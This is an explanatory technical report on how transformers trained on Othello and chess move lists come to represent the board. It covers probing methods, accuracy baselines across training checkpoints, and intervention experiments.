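# When Othello and chess transformers learn the board: probe accuracy across training

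## Othello, chess and the models that learn them from move lists

Researchers train small language models on the move lists of board games to find out what a network learns about a world it never receives as input. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, and was trained only on lists of Othello moves, without the board, the colours or the rules. Yet a simple classifier can recover what stands on nearly every square from the trained network's internal activations, and similar results hold for chess. How this representation of the board develops during training has been studied much less. Understanding it requires knowing the rules of Othello, the two ways of writing chess moves, and roughly what a transformer computes.

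### Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, with columns labelled by letter and rows by number. The game starts with four discs in the centre, white on D4 and E5 and black on D5 and E4. Black moves first. Players must place each new disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight run of one or more opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between it and another of their own discs. They then flip the discs in every such run. A player with no legal move must pass. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

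In the sample game that accompanies the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black opens on C4. The white disc on D4 now lies between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White answers on C3, and the same disc turns white again because it lies diagonally between white discs on C3 and E5. The move list for these two turns is C4, C3, which doesn't include D4 even though the disc there changed colour twice.

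Some facts about the board are much easier to extract from the move list than others. Discs never leave the board or change squares, so a square is occupied if it is one of the central four or if its name has already appeared in the list. A disc's colour is harder to work out because it depends on every move that has flipped the disc since it was placed, and whether a given move flipped it depends on the colours along the line at that moment. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda writes that this calculation seems much harder than its chess equivalent, since a single move can recolour discs far away from it.

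### Two notations for chess

A chess move involves a piece, a departure square and an arrival square, and the notations that researchers feed to their models usually omit one of the three. Online game collections use PGN (Portable Game Notation), which gives the piece and the arrival square. Nf3 is a knight to f3, and e4 is a pawn to e4. PGN indicates the departure square only when two pieces of the same kind could legally make the move, so how a move is written depends on the position. The *PGN-Standard* gives an example with white knights on c3 and g1 and a vacant e2, where the two knight moves to e2 are written Nce2 and Nge2. But if a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to the king on e1, only the g1 knight can legally move to e2, and the correct text is Ne2.

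Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, fed PGN to transformers one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters. These models predict "Nf3" as three separate characters, and they also predict each digit, dot and space around it. Karvonen trained an 8-layer model and a 16-layer model on 16 million human games from Lichess. The 8-layer model produced legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer model 99.8%.

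The other notation gives a move's starting and arrival squares but omits the piece. FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*, the international chess federation's rules for recording games, permits a long form that includes the piece and both squares, as in Ng1f3. UCI (Universal Chess Interface) shortens this to g1f3. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on UCI games, with each square name as one token, the unit that a model reads and predicts. They preferred UCI because it let them test predictions for a specific piece. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6, the letter B could begin a move by either white bishop, whereas f1 identifies one of them. So they fed the model the game followed by "f1" and checked which arrival square it predicted. An answer of g2 would suggest that the model had lost track of the pawn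 on that square. With 200,000 training games, the model gave a legal arrival square 97.7% of the time.

A network trained on PGN must infer which square the piece left, while one trained on UCI must keep track of what kind of piece stood on the departure square, possibly from the start of the game. Neither notation records every change to the board. In FIDE's sample game, White's sixth move, exd6, is an en passant capture (the special capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares). It removes a black pawn from d5, a square that neither notation names.

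### From a move list to a vector

All these models learn to assign a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far. Training starts from random weights, and each step adjusts them slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In randomly played Othello, if *k* moves are legal and all are equally likely, the lowest possible average penalty is log *k*, which a model reaches only by assigning 1/*k* to each legal move and zero to every other token. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the trained network as having learned this uniform distribution. The penalty is calculated without reference to the board, but the legal moves depend on the board, so tracking it is one way to lower the penalty.

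Inside Othello-GPT, each move first becomes a vector of 512 numbers, looked up in a table with one entry per playable square. This vector is the start of the *residual stream* at that move. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding (the looked-up vector) and the outputs of all layers so far. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from the streams at earlier moves into the stream at the current one, and its MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes the current stream on its own. Both parts add their results to the stream:

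$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_h \text{Att}_h(x^{l})_t, \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

Here *t* counts moves and *l* counts layers, and attention can use earlier moves but not later ones. After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream vector at move *t* into one score per playable square. That vector must therefore contain all the information about the position that the model uses to predict the next move.

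To find out whether the 512-number vector contains the *board state*, meaning what stands on each of the 64 squares after a given sequence of moves, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that outputs the state of a square. They train it separately on activations from many games and keep the network's own weights frozen. A linear probe computes only softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the vector, *W* has one row of weights per possible answer, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer in between. Nanda points out that a sufficiently powerful probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself, so a good score wouldn't show that the network had done so. A linear probe can do little of that computation. Even so, Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw score means little until one knows how much of it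 simpler information already provides.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network's weights saved at one moment of training. A researcher with checkpoints from throughout training can train new probes on each one and plot probe accuracy against training time. With only the final weights, the researcher can probe what the network has learned by the end of training, but not how that developed.

### The original Othello-GPT study

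Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model only memorises surface statistics of its training text or builds some model of the process behind the text. Toshniwal and colleagues had shown that a chess model behaves as if it tracked the board, but had not examined how it might represent the board internally. Li and colleagues used Othello, which is simpler than chess but still has far too many possible games to memorise.

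Their network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network receives each square as an index number (A4 is word 4 and H6 is word 58), and nothing in the input indicates that two squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on championship games drawn from about 140,000 that people had played to win.

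On games held out from training, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, giving a *legal-move rate* (the share of positions in which the top prediction is legal) of 99.99%. The championship version's top prediction was illegal in 5.17% of positions, and the untrained network's in 93.29%. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that began with one particular opening move of the four available, a quarter of the game tree. This copy's top prediction was illegal in 0.02% of positions. Different move orders can lead to the same board, so the test games could include boards that also appeared in training, but they had new move sequences, which are the network's only input.

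Li and colleagues used probes to label each square black, white or empty from the activations after each of the eight layers. Linear probes on the synthetic version had an error of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error of 11.3% after the first layer, which fell to 1.7% after the seventh and rose to 4.6% after the eighth. These errors come from different layers of a finished network, so they don't show how accuracy changed during training. When Li and colleagues used the nonlinear probes to edit the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, so the network evidently uses the information that the probes read. They concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

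### Mine, yours and empty

The conclusion about form did not last. Nanda examined the released weights and found a neuron in layer 5 that responded on odd-numbered moves when one particular square was white and another black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours of those two squares were exchanged. Relative to the player about to move, the pattern is constant: one square is empty, the next along the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own disc, which makes a move on the empty square legal.

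Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this observation systematically on the same network. They labelled squares *mine*, *yours* or *empty* instead of black, white or empty, where "mine" means belonging to the player to move. Linear probes reached an accuracy of 99.6% with these labels. With the black, white and empty labels, linear probes on the same activations reached at most 75.0%, and nonlinear probes at most 98.7%.

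A linear probe has trouble reading a disc's colour if the model stores whether the disc is mine or yours, because converting one to the other takes a multiplication. Let *m* be the coordinate along the residual stream's direction for some square, with +1 meaning that the disc there is mine and −1 that it is yours, and let *s* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with black as +1, is then *s* × *m*. A linear probe can only add weighted coordinates, so any weight on *m* that gives the right colour on Black's turns gives the wrong one on White's, and over a whole game the probe can only roughly guess. Emptiness does not depend on whose turn it is, so it does not cause this problem. A game starts with 4 discs and gains one per move, so about 53% of squares are occupied in an average position, and guessing the colour of each disc at random would produce an error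 of about 26%. The best linear probes for black, white and empty did only somewhat better, with an error of 25.0% for Nanda and colleagues and 20.4% for Li and colleagues. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes were doing this.

The sample opening shows how the two labellings differ. After Black plays C4, it is White's turn and the disc on D4 is black, so its label is "yours". White's C3 flips that disc to white, but it is now Black's turn, so the label is still "yours". The disc on E5 stays white throughout, yet its label changes from "mine" to "yours". White's legal moves are the ones Black would have if every disc's colour were swapped, so a network that stores discs as "mine" and "yours" can use the same weights to predict both players' moves. Karvonen applied the convention to chess by training one set of probes for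 White's moves and another for Black's.

### What the first studies left open

Neither study probed a model during training. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the finished weights that Li and colleagues had released. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues had already probed DeepMind's self-taught chess program at many training checkpoints in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). Their "what-when-where" plots showed which concept became readable, when in training, and at what depth in the network. Li and colleagues borrowed this format for their "what-how-where" plot, but replaced training time with the number of hidden units in the probe. They also have plots with "when" in the name, where it refers to the number of moves played in a game. Later work has also probed finished models. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for instance, fits linear probes for empty, mine and theirs after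 every layer of a trained 25.3-million-parameter Othello-GPT.

Two questions remain about what happens in between. The first is whether parts of the board become readable in a fixed order during training, such as occupied squares before the colour of the discs on them, or the location of chess pieces before the squares they attack. The rules make some orders seem likely, since occupancy in Othello depends only on the squares named in the move list while colour also depends on the flips, but the order still has to be measured. The second question is whether probe accuracy climbs smoothly over many training steps or stays flat and then jumps. Probing only the untrained and finished networks cannot answer the second question, because a slow climb and a sudden jump can start and end at the same scores.

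## How a probe accuracy curve is made and read

A curve of probe accuracy against training time has one point per checkpoint, and each point requires its own probing experiment. The researcher freezes the checkpoint's weights, runs the model on games held out from its training data, and records the residual stream after every layer at every move. A separate program replays those games and provides the correct answers by listing what is on each square. The researcher then trains a probe for each layer and square on some of the games, tests it on the rest, and repeats this for the next checkpoint.

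A single point on the curve can require many probes. For each layer of a chess model, Karvonen fitted 64 probes for White's moves and 64 for Black's. Each has 512 × 13 weights, because a square can be empty or hold any of twelve kinds of piece. That makes 1,024 probes for the 8-layer model, fitted on 10,000 games and tested on another 10,000. Fitting took only minutes on one GPU in *From States to Dynamics*, so the number of points on a curve depends mostly on how many saved checkpoints are available.

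The usual score is the share of squares that the probes get right. For layer *l* at training step *s*, over *N* test positions,

$$a_l(s) = \frac{1}{64N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{64}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{b}_{n,j}^{\,l,s} = b_{n,j}\right]$$

where *b* is the true state of square *j* in position *n*, the hatted *b* is the probe's answer, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Not every study uses this score. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trains its Othello probes for regression and reports Pearson correlations, which come out lower than the published accuracies and don't belong on the same axis.

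Two positions one move apart in the same game agree on most squares, so the test positions should come from games not used to fit the probe. Garg split the data by whole games. Li and colleagues randomly split individual pairs of activation and square state, which is a less strict test.

The researcher also has to decide which layer the curve follows. In the finished Othello-GPT, this hardly matters near the top of the network, where *From States to Dynamics* gives accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% at layers 5, 6 and 7. The layers may differ more at an early checkpoint. One option is to plot the best layer at each checkpoint, choosing it on a separate set of games from the one used to measure accuracy. Otherwise the curve shows the highest of eight noisy measurements, which is likely to be too high. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across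 Training*, followed probes through the training of language models and excluded one of their older plots because they had picked its layers by test accuracy.

### New probes or an old one

The procedure above fits new probes at every checkpoint. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) does this for deep classifiers, with a separate linear probe for each layer at each sampled training epoch. The alternative is to fit one probe on the final model and apply it unchanged to earlier checkpoints. This shows only when the model began to store the board along the directions it uses at the end. An early checkpoint could hold the same information along other directions, and the final model's probe would not detect it.

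Evidence from language models suggests that this mismatch can be large. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether a probe could read which task a prompt had paired with a given name as reinforcement learning on coding problems changed the model. The accuracy of a probe fitted once at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Accuracy fell only to 79.2% when probes were refitted at each checkpoint, so about half of the original drop occurred because the probe was out of date. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model still in training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. Both studies applied probes to later checkpoints, but applying a probe from the final model to earlier checkpoints has the same problem. Fitting new probes at each checkpoint is a better way to find when the board first becomes readable.

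### Floors and headroom

Linear probes that classify each square as black, white or empty are more than 70% accurate even on an untrained Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues measured errors of 26.7% after the first layer, rising to 28.9% after the eighth. This did not surprise them, since even a random network preserves some information about the moves. Attention with random weights mixes earlier moves into the current vector, and a probe can partly recover from that mixture which squares have been played. Probes with a hidden layer did little better on the same network, with errors of 25.4% to 26.4%.

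A cruder baseline is the accuracy of always answering "empty", which is about 47% because about 53% of squares are occupied in an average position. Li and colleagues give 52.95% for this baseline in a passage on error rates, and that figure is the error, although a footnote in the same paper puts the error at 47%. In Garg's sample of games, always answering "empty" is right 46% of the time. Nanda and colleagues list accuracies of only 34% to 37% for probes on an untrained network, which is too low to be a valid baseline because a probe could do better by ignoring its input and always answering "empty".

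In chess, Karvonen's best probes scored 75.0% on an untrained 8-layer network and 74.7% on an untrained 16-layer network, compared with 99.1% and 99.6% after training. An accuracy of 80% in the middle of training would therefore mean that the network had learned almost nothing.

An untrained network is a convenient floor because it is the first point of the curve anyway, but it doesn't show what the model must compute to rise above it. Garg proposes choosing the floor to fit the question. Let *T* be the fact that the probe should read, *I* the full input, and *O* some restricted part or summary of the input that leaves out the computation of interest. The floor is the share of the variance of *T* that the best possible predictor could explain from *O* alone, and the ceiling is the share it could explain from *I*:

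$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. For labels such as mine, yours and empty, Garg uses accuracy in place of explained variance. A probe with accuracy *a*, floor *f* and ceiling *c* then covers this share of the headroom:

$$U = \frac{a - f}{c - f}$$

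In Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. To find the floor, Garg trained classifiers on increasingly detailed summaries of the move list, all made without simulating flips. Classifiers given only the move number and the square's position reached 62% accuracy. Adding whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and how far it lies from the latest move raised accuracy to 66%. The most detailed summary records who placed a disc on each square and how long ago. This amounts to the no-flip board, which is how the board would look if players never turned discs over. Classifiers given this summary reached 80% when labelling squares black, white or empty, and 81% when labelling them mine, yours or empty. Higher accuracy than this requires information about flips.

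On the finished Othello-GPT, Garg's linear probe with relative labels had an accuracy of 0.986 and covered 92% of the headroom above this floor. With black, white and empty labels, the linear probe had an accuracy of 0.745, which is below the no-flip floor, so its share of the headroom is negative (−30%). A nonlinear probe with those labels reached 0.892 and covered 45%. These shares are probably somewhat low, because Garg fitted the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original studies used. But using rules of thumb to guess flips would raise the floor and lower the shares.

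A linear probe with the relative labels reads the flips from the same network almost perfectly, so the negative share does not mean that the network lacks them. Headroom is specific to each combination of label and probe type, and a poor score may only mean that the label is a bad match for the probe. Linear black/white/empty probes start at about 73% on an untrained network, below the no-flip floor of 80%. The first seven points of any rise in a training curve could therefore come from a cleaner record of who played where, before the model computes any flips.

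Probe accuracy depends on the test games as well as the model. In a different experiment, Garg tested transformers on data unlike their training data, and the raw probe score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling fell too, and the share of headroom rose from 78% to 82%. Checkpoints on a curve are comparable only if they are all tested on the same games, and curves from different kinds of games need separate floors.

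### Comparing the order of two labels

The same raw accuracy can reflect different amounts of progress on different labels. Suppose that probes at some checkpoint score 90% on both an easy label (whether a square is occupied) and a hard one (mine, yours or empty). A model can reach 90% on the easy label by doing little more than remembering the squares in the move list. The simplest guess, which requires only the move number, is to answer "empty" while fewer than half the squares are full and "occupied" from then on. Averaged over a game, this guess is right about 73% of the time, so 90% covers 17 of the remaining 27 points, or almost two thirds. For the hard label, the no-flip floor is 81%, so 90% covers 9 of the remaining 19 points, or slightly less than half.

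The table adds the results for constant guesses, and shows how much depends on the floor.

| Label | Floor | Floor accuracy | Headroom covered at 90% | Accuracy at half the headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied or empty | always "occupied" | 53% | 79% | 77% |
| Occupied or empty | move number only | 73% | 63% | 87% |
| Mine, yours or empty | always "empty" | 46% | 81% | 73% |
| Mine, yours or empty | no-flip board | 81% | 47% | 91% |

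The last column can be used to compare when labels are learned, by finding the first training step at which the probe covers half of each label's headroom. Suppose there are checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps, with accuracies of 80%, 91%, 98% and 99% for occupancy and 70%, 84%, 89% and 95% for the three-way label (mine, yours or empty). With the move-number floor, occupancy passes its halfway mark of 87% at step 2,000. With the no-flip floor, the three-way label passes its mark of 91% only at step 8,000. If the researcher had instead used always "empty" as the floor for the three-way label, its mark would have been 73%, and both labels would have passed at step 2,000 with the same model. Garg recommends fixing the floor before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors when none is obviously right. The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precisely the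 method can date a label.

The occupancy and three-way labels also have a built-in order. A probe that correctly labels a square "mine" has also correctly identified it as occupied, so three-way accuracy can never exceed the occupancy accuracy computed from the same answers. Raw curves would therefore show occupancy ahead even in a model that learned both together. Fitting a mine-or-yours probe on occupied squares alone gives a cleaner comparison. The no-flip floor on those squares is 65%, and including the empty squares raises it to the 81% for the whole board.

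The choice of floor matters much less for a single curve. Subtracting one constant and dividing by another stretches the curve vertically but doesn't change whether it rises smoothly or jumps.

### Squares and whole boards

A probe can get nearly every square right and still get many whole boards wrong. If it gets 99.2% of squares right and its errors are independent, the chance that all 64 are right is 0.992 to the power of 64, or about 60%. Small differences in per-square accuracy near 100% therefore become larger differences in whole-board accuracy. Under the same assumption, accuracies of 99.40% and 99.48% at layers 5 and 6 of Othello-GPT would mean that 68% and 72% of whole boards are right.

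Real errors aren't independent and often fall on the same board. A model that loses track of a chess piece, for example, tends to get both its old square and its new one wrong. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks directly to output the position after every move, as 64 squares plus 11 further labels such as castling rights. Their smallest transformer got 95.83% of labels right on human games. Independent errors would have left 4% of positions entirely correct, but the measured figure was 26.69%. The next larger transformer got 99.45% of labels right. Independent errors would have left 66% of its positions entirely correct, and the measured figure was 74.44%. The move predictors in this report weren't trained to output the board, but the arithmetic of clustered errors is the same for them. Errors still add up over a whole game, and the second transformer tracked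 only 11.91% of games without a mistake.

Whole-board accuracy can also make steady learning look like a sudden late jump. If errors on different squares are independent, raising per-square accuracy from 90% to 95% raises whole-board accuracy from 0.1% to 4%, while going from 95% to 99% raises it to 53%. A plot of whole-board accuracy therefore needs the per-square curve beside it.

### Layer, move number and training step

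The horizontal axis of a probe plot may show the layer, the move number or the training step, and papers use words like "when", "early" and "learns" for all three.

A plot of probe accuracy over layers describes one network at one moment. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that the accuracy of linear probes with relative labels rises from 90.8% after layer 1 to 99.5% after layer 6 in a trained 8-layer model. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) ask how such models construct their world models during training, but they also measure across layers. They fitted linear probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many rarely active features) to each layer of a trained Othello model. Probe accuracy rose with depth. Features for edges and corners stood out in layer 1, and features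 for discs that can no longer be flipped were most common in layers 2 to 4. These results locate features in a finished network. Because training adjusts all the layers at every step, the features in layer 1 need not have appeared before those in layer 4.

Move number measures time within a game. Li and colleagues grouped squares by how many moves each had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size did best on squares that had been in that state for some time but not too long. They took this as a sign that the network is uncertain around the time a square changes and later forgets its state. The baseline accuracy also changes with move number. Always answering "empty" is right for 92% of squares after the first move and 16% after the fiftieth, so a probe's accuracy may fall late in the game only because fewer squares are easy to classify.

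Only a curve plotted against training step shows when the model acquired something. Each point on the curve is probe accuracy averaged over moves at a chosen layer, so the layer and the mix of positions must be fixed, or at least known, along the curve.

### Readable boards that the model does not use

A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but the model's later layers might not use it. If they don't, a rising curve would track a by-product of training that has no effect on the model's moves.

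Intervention experiments answer this objection for the finished Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and edited the activations until the probe read one chosen disc as the other colour. They repeated the edit in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise restore the original information. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the edited board with the model's top *N* predictions, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Predictions from the unedited activations had 2.68 errors on average, and the edit cut this to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 just by adding the linear probe's direction to the residual stream. In chess, Karvonen edited the activations to erase a piece that the model was about to move. The share of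 its moves that were legal without that piece rose from about 41% to 90% in the 8-layer model and 92% in the 16-layer one.

These results don't hold for every model whose board a probe can read. Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello models with between one and eight layers. They took a position with two possible next moves, played one, edited the activations to match the board after the other, and checked whether the model's predictions changed to match. The predictions did change in a model with four layers and one attention head, much as they did in the 8-layer model. In one-layer models, the edits had no such effect, even though the probe could read the board about as well as after the first layer of a deeper model. Even the smallest of these models made legal moves about 95% of the time, so it must have found them some other way. Similarly, edits to the last two layers of the 8-layer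 model did nothing, although probes read the board from those layers almost perfectly. Hazineh and colleagues suspect that the model has already used the board information in its middle layers.

How much the model uses its internal board can also vary within a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves could sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in those late positions, with an average error of 0.112, so the model seems to combine the board with some shortcut. In chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports only a weak causal link between the probed board and the predicted move. When its adversarial move sequences led the model to predict illegal moves, the probed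 board was closer to the truth than the prediction.

An early checkpoint of a deep model might resemble the one-layer model, whose partly readable board has little to do with its high legal-move rate. The 90.8% probe accuracy after one layer covers only about half of the gap between the no-flip floor and perfect accuracy, so the unused board is also far from complete. Probe accuracy at such a checkpoint shows whether the board information is present by then, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention on the same checkpoint. The intervention needs a new baseline, because a model that still predicts many illegal moves makes errors that no edit to the board will remove.

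Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this kind of test at several points in the training of Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints. Whenever the model's answer differed from the probe's, they pushed the activations towards the probe's answer. This corrected 1.9% of the wrong answers early in training and 66.8% at the end. The probe may be responsible for some of the early failures, since at step 8,000 pushing towards its answer corrected 56 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the correct answer corrected 239. At step 1,000, even pushing towards the correct answer corrected only 9 of 324, compared with 5 for a push in a random direction. In Othello and chess, the researcher always knows the true board and can push towards the correct answer, which rules out a wrong target as the cause of a failed edit. But even a successful edit doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when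 its activations aren't edited.

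## Which squares are occupied in Othello

Occupancy is the easiest part of the Othello board to work out from a move list, because discs stay where players put them. A square outside the central four is occupied if its token has appeared in the list, no matter when or who played it. Li and colleagues point out that this makes occupancy a linear function of the input. They therefore didn't probe it separately, and probed only for whether each square was black, white or empty.

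Tracking occupancy alone also lowers the training penalty, because a legal move must land on an empty square. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 60 tokens has a penalty of log 60, or 4.09 with natural logarithms. If it excludes the squares already in the move list, the penalty after *t* moves falls to log(60 − *t*), which averages 3.13 over a game. In *From States to Dynamics*, the total probability that the trained Othello-GPT gave to all illegal moves rose during the game but reached only 7.1% at move 58, so at least 92.9% was still on empty squares.

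### Reading occupancy from an average

A single attention head is enough to make occupancy linearly readable. Suppose that the head gives equal weight to every move so far. Let *e<sub>i</sub>* be the embedding of square *i*, *M* the matrix that the head applies to whatever it reads, and *m<sub>s</sub>* the square played at move *s*. After *t* moves, the head adds this vector to the residual stream:

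$$h_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} M e_{m_s} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{60} n_i\, M e_i$$

Here *n<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if square *i* has appeared in the move list and 0 if it hasn't. The two sums are equal because no square appears twice. If the 60 vectors *Me<sub>i</sub>* are linearly independent, then for each square *j* there is a direction *w<sub>j</sub>* whose dot product is 1 with *Me<sub>j</sub>* and 0 with all the others. A linear probe that uses this direction gets

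$$w_j \cdot h_t = \frac{n_j}{t}$$

which is zero for an empty square and positive for an occupied one. After the opening moves C4 and C3, for example, the probes for those two squares read ½ and the other 58 read 0. The central four squares need no reading, since they are always occupied.

Sixty independent vectors need at least 60 dimensions. Othello-GPT divides its 512 dimensions among 8 heads, which gives each head 64, so one head has just enough dimensions to represent the whole board. In practice, several heads can each represent part of the board.

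The weakness of this scheme is that the factor 1/*t* shrinks the reading for an occupied square as the game goes on. That reading falls from 1 after the first move to 0.1 after the tenth and 0.017 after the fifty-ninth, while the reading for an empty square stays at 0. With exact arithmetic, a cut-off of 0.01 would separate the two throughout the game, but the residual stream also contains other information, and any of it that overlaps with *w<sub>j</sub>* disturbs the reading. The probe can adjust its cut-off during the game because the network also adds a vector for the move number to each embedding. The best cut-off is halfway between the two readings, at 1/(2*t*). A disturbance of 0.05 is then harmless at move 5, where the margin is 0.1, but can cause errors from move 10 onwards. GPT-type networks rescale the stream before each layer uses it, which partly offsets this decline.

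The weights needn't be equal. If the head gives weight *a* to the move that filled square *j*, the probe reads *a* instead of 1/*t*. The result is still linear in the input as long as the weights depend only on the positions of the moves in the list. Trained heads come close to meeting this condition. According to *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, the attention weights hardly change from game to game, with an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games. They also tend to be smaller for more distant moves, so the probe reads a smaller value for an old disc than for a recent one, in addition to the general decline as the list grows.

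### The first layer of the finished network

Nanda and colleagues looked for this mechanism in the weights of the trained Othello-GPT. They passed each square's embedding through the matrices of the first-layer heads to get the vector *Me<sub>i</sub>* above, then compared it with their linear probe's "empty" direction for the same square. A head that marks a square as played should write the opposite of "empty", so the cosine similarity should be close to −1. It averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares.

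They then measured how well a linear probe separated empty from occupied squares in 1,000 test games. Its accuracy was 76.8% on the stream before the first attention heads and 98.9% immediately after them, before the first MLP. The lower figure is only slightly above the 73% achievable from the move number alone, as expected, since the stream at that point contains only the latest move and its number. The first set of attention heads raises the probe's accuracy from 14% to 96% of the way between 73% and a perfect score.

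An accuracy of 98.9% means the probe misclassifies about 0.7 squares per position. If fading causes these errors, most should be on squares that players filled many moves earlier. Even the three-way probe is 99.6% accurate in later layers, so those layers must correct many of these errors.

Nanda and colleagues also checked the mechanism on actual games. They collected 4,569 partial games containing a chosen move, such as A4, and replaced that move with another that kept the game legal. They then measured how much each first-layer head's output changed the probe's probability that A4 was empty. Some heads changed this probability only when the player to move had played A4, and others only when the opponent had. Each head therefore averages over only one player's moves, and the probe adds the heads' outputs together. This slows the fading, since each head spreads its attention over half as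 many moves. The research note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* gives the same account, based on following the square B3 through a game in which it was the thirtieth move. The embedding marks the square as just played, and some of the first-layer heads pass this information on to later positions.

*othello gpt 0* (2025), a smaller replication, found an even clearer result in a transformer with 8 layers, 8 heads and 256 dimensions, trained on 2 million random games on a 6 by 6 board. A separate probe for "empty" was already perfect after the first attention heads. Half the squares are empty on average, so always giving the same answer would be right only about half the time. Three-way accuracy peaked at just over 98% in the middle layers. The smaller board makes the task easier, because there are only 32 moves and the signal has less time to fade. Each head also has 32 dimensions,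 as many as there are playable squares. The directions for "empty" were nearly perpendicular to those that separate the two players' discs, so the network stores occupancy largely separately from colour.

Both networks had finished training, so these results show that occupancy needs very little depth, but not when it appeared.

### What an untrained network preserves

The averaging argument also applies to untrained networks. An untrained network gives each square a random embedding but uses the same one every time that square appears. Sixty random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, and they remain so after multiplication by the random matrices of several heads together. Untrained attention also tends to be close to an equal average, because small random weights give all earlier moves similar scores. An untrained transformer therefore already contains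 a rough version of the circuit, and the probe only has to learn which random direction belongs to which square.

Probes on language models show a similar effect, and Garg lists high accuracy on encoders with random weights among the known problems with raw probe scores. In Othello, Li and colleagues plotted the weight vectors of their probes and found that even the untrained network's probes formed a jumbled version of the board's grid. The untrained network has no information about which squares are neighbours, so this pattern must come from the games used to train the probes, in which, for instance, neighbouring squares often fill at around the same time.

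The three-way score on the untrained network, 73.3% after the first layer, gives a rough estimate of occupancy accuracy. About 47 of every 100 squares are empty, so even if the probe labelled all of these correctly, it must also have given the right colour for at least 26 occupied squares. On occupied squares alone, Garg's no-flip floor for these labels is 64%. If the probe did no better than this on the squares it recognised as occupied, it must have recognised at least 41 of them, so its occupancy accuracy was about 88% or more. If it got no more than half of the colours right, the same score would require almost perfect occupancy accuracy.

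The estimate depends on that assumption about colour, but a second comparison also indicates that the untrained network's activations probably contain traces of older moves. Its 73.3% accuracy is well above the 66% that Garg's classifiers reached from the last four moves.

### Why occupancy should come first

Given these facts, a probe for occupancy should score far above chance at the first checkpoint, improve early in training, and level off before probes for colour do.

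One reason is the head start from random weights. Another is that a crude occupancy circuit is useful before anything else in the network works. The output map only has to lower a square's score when the averaging head marks it as played, which is a linear operation. Similarly, *othello gpt 0* lets its model learn separate input and output vectors for each square because the square just played is never a legal next move. Colour is harder to learn. To work out a flip, the network has to combine the colours of several squares along a line and check that none of them is empty.

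No published study appears to give an occupancy-only probe score for an untrained Othello network or an early checkpoint, so the prediction remains untested.

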